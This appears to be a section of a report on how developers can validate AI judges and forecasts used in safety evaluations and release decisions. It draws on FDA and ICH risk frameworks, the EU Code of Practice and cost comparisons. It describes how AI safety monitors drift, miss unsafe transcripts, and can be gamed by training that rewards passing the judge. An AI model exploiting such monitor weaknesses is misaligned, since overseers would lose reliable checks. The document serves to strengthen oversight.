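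An evaluator can check a warning that a reworded request will cause failures by running that request a few dozen times, but she can't quickly check a forecast that failures are extremely rare. If she has made 100,000 runs without a failure, she can defend an upper limit of only three in 100,000 on the failure rate, even if the forecast is one in a billion.

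## Validating a predictor and deciding when to rely on it

A predictor needs more testing when a wrong decision would do more harm and when other evidence is less likely to reveal the mistake. An evaluator who uses forecasts only to decide which tests to run first can accept large errors, because the tests will expose them. If a forecast replaces the last test before release, users may be the first to find out that it was wrong.

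### How strict the validation should be

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft, turns these two considerations into a framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. A company first states the question it wants to answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the answer. Next it rates the model's risk by combining two things:

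- model influence, or how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence
- decision consequence, or how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be

The remaining steps are to plan the validation, carry it out, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours in hospital. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model checks images of vials for the right volume of drug. Wrong volumes could cause medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low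 and the risk is medium.

The transcript audit can resemble either example. A developer who releases a system because an AI judge found few unsafe answers is relying on the judge alone, as in the hospital case. If experts also grade a random sample, the audit is more like the vial case, and the risk is lower even though the judge is no more accurate.

A second document, the FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), covers computer models of all kinds, including machine learning. It combines influence and consequence in much the same way but can be stricter when the two ratings differ, because the more influential rating may determine the risk. A company might therefore have to treat the vial model as high-risk. M15 also calls for an assessment of how far the company's plan departs from what regulators normally expect. Replacing a control arm with predictions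 would be a large departure, but adjusting for a prognostic score would not, since European regulators have already accepted PROCOVA.

The International Council for Harmonisation adopted the final version of M15 in January 2026, and the FDA issued it as guidance in June. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) has the same status in the EU. The FDA's AI framework is still a draft. Comments closed in April 2025, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, and Yang listed it as a draft in November 2026. The agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, and Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports uncertainty about who now leads its AI work.

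Neither document applies to AI safety evaluations, but the reasoning carries over easily, as does the FDA's advice for when a model's validation falls short. The company can then add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, introduce controls to limit the harm, change the modelling approach, or stop using the model for that purpose. An AI developer could limit the harm by releasing a system to a few closely monitored users first.

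### What the EU code lets a developer skip

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, developers must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market, but they don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. During development, they can use lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at points they have chosen in advance.

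The code also makes an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers normally have to use qualified independent evaluators, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says they may skip this if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of a similarly safe model also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

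The reference model must have already been shown to comply with the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. The comparison between the two models partly uses their benchmark scores. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer shows that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them.

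This exception relies on a prediction, because nobody has fully tested the smaller model and the developer infers its safety from the larger one's. The inference is fairly strong for dangerous capabilities, because the developer is predicting a less capable model from a more capable one, and the large errors in benchmark prediction came from predicting in the opposite direction. It is weaker for behaviour, since a smaller model may be worse at chemistry but easier to persuade to help with a crime. The condition about similar safeguards helps only if the safeguards work equally well on both models, which the developer would have to test.

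The exception could also let risk build up gradually, like biocreep in drug trials, if a model evaluated under it could serve as the reference for the next one. The reference should therefore always be a model that has been through the full process.

The code requires developers to forecast, for planning purposes, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. They may use surveys and combined forecasts. The code's preamble says that more efficient methods deserve wider adoption if a developer can demonstrate that the methods achieve equal or better safety. A well-validated predictor might qualify if the developer provided that evidence.

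### Setting the test before seeing the results

A developer should finalize the predictor and the standard it must meet before she sees how well it performs. M15 recommends writing the criteria down before accessing the data or running the analysis. For a language model, this means recording the exact version and prompt and storing every forecast. Otherwise she could try ten prompts and report only the one that happened to work.

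A predictor should be accurate enough that its error wouldn't change the decision. If the limit for release is 1% and an evaluator expects a forecast of about 0.6%, the largest underestimate she can accept is 0.4 percentage points. A high correlation with past results wouldn't show that the predictor meets this standard.

She should then test the predictor on systems released after its training data ends, since a language model may have memorized older results. In its draft, the FDA asks for the same independence in drug development, such as by testing a model on data from a different clinical trial. The test systems should include some that are stronger than any the predictor has learned from, and some trained in a new way. The benchmark predictors failed on systems like these, and a new release may well be one of them.

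Even if a predictor stays within the error limit on all ten systems in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for similar systems is still 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would require testing 59 systems with no failures, and few developers have real measurements for 59 comparable systems.

With so few systems, she should report the worst error as well as the average. A predictor that is off by 0.1 points on nine systems and 2 points on the tenth has an average error of 0.29 points. If the tenth was the only one trained in a new way, the average is a poor guide to the predictor's error on the next system trained that way.

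### Prediction evaluations

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan (GovAI, an AI governance research group) proposes prediction evaluations, which test whether developers understand their own models well enough to predict how those models will behave. In the main example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model.

1. The regulator looks at the developer's own test results and builds a new set of tests. These involve the same kind of task but a wider variety of inputs.
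2. The developer works in a monitored environment where she cannot run the new tests.
3. The regulator describes the tests to her in detail.
4. For each test, she predicts whether the model will succeed, answering yes or no.
5. She submits her predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

If she does little better than chance, her claims about the model's safety deserve less trust. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until her predictions improve.

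Chan gives 50% as the score expected from chance, but that can be too easy to beat. If a model fails nine tasks in ten, predicting failure every time scores 90%. To avoid this problem, the regulator could follow Chan's other suggestion and compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power was used to train it. A developer who can't beat that group has probably learned little from her own tests.

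Underestimating a dangerous capability is a worse mistake than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalises only underestimates, developers will predict that every model has every dangerous capability. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan offers this as something to try and reports no results. Chan also raises the main objection, which is that the developer could skip the predictions and run more tests. If those tests all suggest that the model is safe, she may be justified in releasing it even if some individual results surprised her. Running more tests is often the better choice when tests are cheap. When they are expensive, she can run a prediction evaluation on a few of them to learn whether to trust predictions about the rest. A regulator could test a language model's predictions in the same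 way, as long as the tests are too new to be in that language model's training data.

### Checking forecasts after release

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts for OpenAI's models after release. They had usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly, but their worst forecast was about 20 times too low. A developer with that record could reasonably use the forecasts to choose which behaviours to investigate first, but could use them to show that a rate is below a fixed limit only if the forecast was far below that limit.

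A comparison with real use can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose the same AI judge counts failures before and after release and catches only a quarter of them. If the developer forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 conversations and the judge later finds 10, the forecast looks perfect even though the true number is 40. Experts therefore also need to grade a random sample of conversations from after release.

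### How quickly judges go out of date

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when the systems it grades change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from four weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on answers from five stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. In each test, the judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the right one.

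All nine combinations of judge and training method were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining the judges on those answers improved their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The models that wrote the answers all came out between June 2024 and March 2025, so a judge can go out of date in less than a year. The judges were also less accurate on questions that were not in their training data.

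Judges transferred more easily to older models than to newer ones. On the weaker models' answers, judges trained on the stronger models' answers scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. A developer who needs one judge for several generations of models should therefore train it on answers from the newest models she has.

Singh and colleagues trained these small judges to grade mathematics. A frontier model grading safety might lose accuracy more slowly. But when failures are as rare as in the transcript audit, even a one-percentage-point rise in a judge's false-alarm rate matters a lot.

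The developer should decide in advance which changes will make her stop relying on the judge. In its draft, the FDA asks drug manufacturers for a similar plan that includes measures of the model's performance, a schedule for checking them and triggers for retesting. For an AI judge, the triggers should include a new version of the judge, a new training method for the evaluated system, a new kind of user, and any training that rewards the system when the judge passes it.

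No list will cover every change, so every evaluation should include some randomly chosen real measurements. The developer should also decide beforehand what result from those measurements would make her stop using the judge. Otherwise, she could easily explain away two or three missed failures as bad luck.

### What one release decision costs

Suppose the developer will release a new version only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its unsafe rate is below 2%. The true rate is 1%, and the judge flags 90% of unsafe transcripts and 2% of safe ones. An expert grade costs $86. The panel of AI judges in *Beyond Prompts* cost about 17 cents a passage, so judging all 20,000 transcripts at that price would cost about $3,400.

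She has three ways to get an interval of about 0.6 percentage points either way. Experts can grade 1,000 random transcripts. They can instead grade 736, and she can combine their grades with the judge's verdicts using prediction-powered inference. Or she can measure the judge's error rates once, on earlier versions of the system, and use them to estimate the unsafe rate from the share of transcripts the judge flags.

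The third plan needs a large validation study. A random sample of 3,500 transcripts would contain about 35 unsafe ones, enough to estimate the judge's catch rate to within ten percentage points and its false-alarm rate to within half a point. The study would cost $301,000. The table also includes 300 expert grades at each release to check that the judge still works.

| Plan | One release | Five releases | Ten releases |
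|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | $86,000 | $430,000 | $860,000 |
| Judge corrected with random expert grades | $67,000 | $334,000 | $667,000 |
| Judge validated once, then checked | $330,000 | $447,000 | $593,000 |

For a single release, validating the judge in advance costs almost four times as much as using experts alone. It becomes cheaper than experts alone at the sixth release and cheaper than the corrected judge at the ninth. If she has to validate the judge again before the ninth release, she will have lost money compared with correcting it each time.

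The corrected judge needs no separate validation, because the experts' grades reveal its errors during the audit. If the judge turned out to be useless on the new version, a developer who had planned to give its verdicts a weight of 0.3 would get an interval of about 0.8 percentage points either way instead of 0.6. She could still release the system if the estimate were 1%. A pilot study to find out how much the judge will save wouldn't be worth paying for, since 225 grades would use up the whole saving of about $19,000 and include only about two unsafe transcripts. If a verdict on a long transcript cost more than about $1.14, running the judge on all 20,000 transcripts would cost more than the expert grades it saved.

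A judge validated on earlier versions of a system can lead a developer to the wrong decision about a new one. Suppose the new version's true unsafe rate is 2.5% and the judge now catches only 45% of unsafe transcripts. It will flag about 3.1% of all transcripts. If the developer corrects that figure using the judge's old error rates, the estimated unsafe rate will be 1.2%. The upper end of the interval around that estimate will be about 1.8%, so the developer will release a system that should have failed.

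Her estimate can also be wrong because the judge has improved. For example, the true unsafe rate might be 2%, while the share of safe transcripts that the judge wrongly flags has fallen from 2% to 1%. If she still corrects for the old error rates, she will estimate an unsafe rate of about 0.9% and mistake the drop in false alarms for a safer system.

The 300 checking grades should therefore cover both transcripts the judge passed and transcripts it flagged. If experts grade 250 random passed transcripts, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least two unsafe ones in the first case, compared with about 4% if the judge's error rates had not changed. If they also grade 50 random flagged transcripts, they will find about 32 unsafe ones in the second case, compared with about 14 if the error rates had not changed.

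She could also skip the $301,000 study and estimate the unsafe rate directly from the 300 grades. But even if experts found no unsafe transcripts among the 250 that the judge passed, up to 1.2% of all passed transcripts could still be unsafe. Adding the unsafe transcripts among those the judge flagged could take the total above her 2% limit. The validation study mainly gives her a better estimate of the share of unsafe transcripts that the judge misses, and that estimate is useful only while the share stays the same.

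A developer can save more by deciding which judgments to buy as the results come in. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses among an AI verdict, an expert grade, and an expert grade on something the AI has already judged, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations that varied the price of expert review, the method cost up to 36% less than using only experts or only AI, whichever was cheaper. In simulations with stricter limits on errors, it cost up to 39% less. When expert review was cheap, the method relied almost entirely on experts.

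These savings assume the developer already knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Ham and colleagues also describe a version for when these rates are unknown, which starts with a pilot sample graded by both the judge and experts. When failures are as rare as in the transcript audit, that pilot may have to be large, so this method too may be worthwhile only for a developer who can reuse the results.
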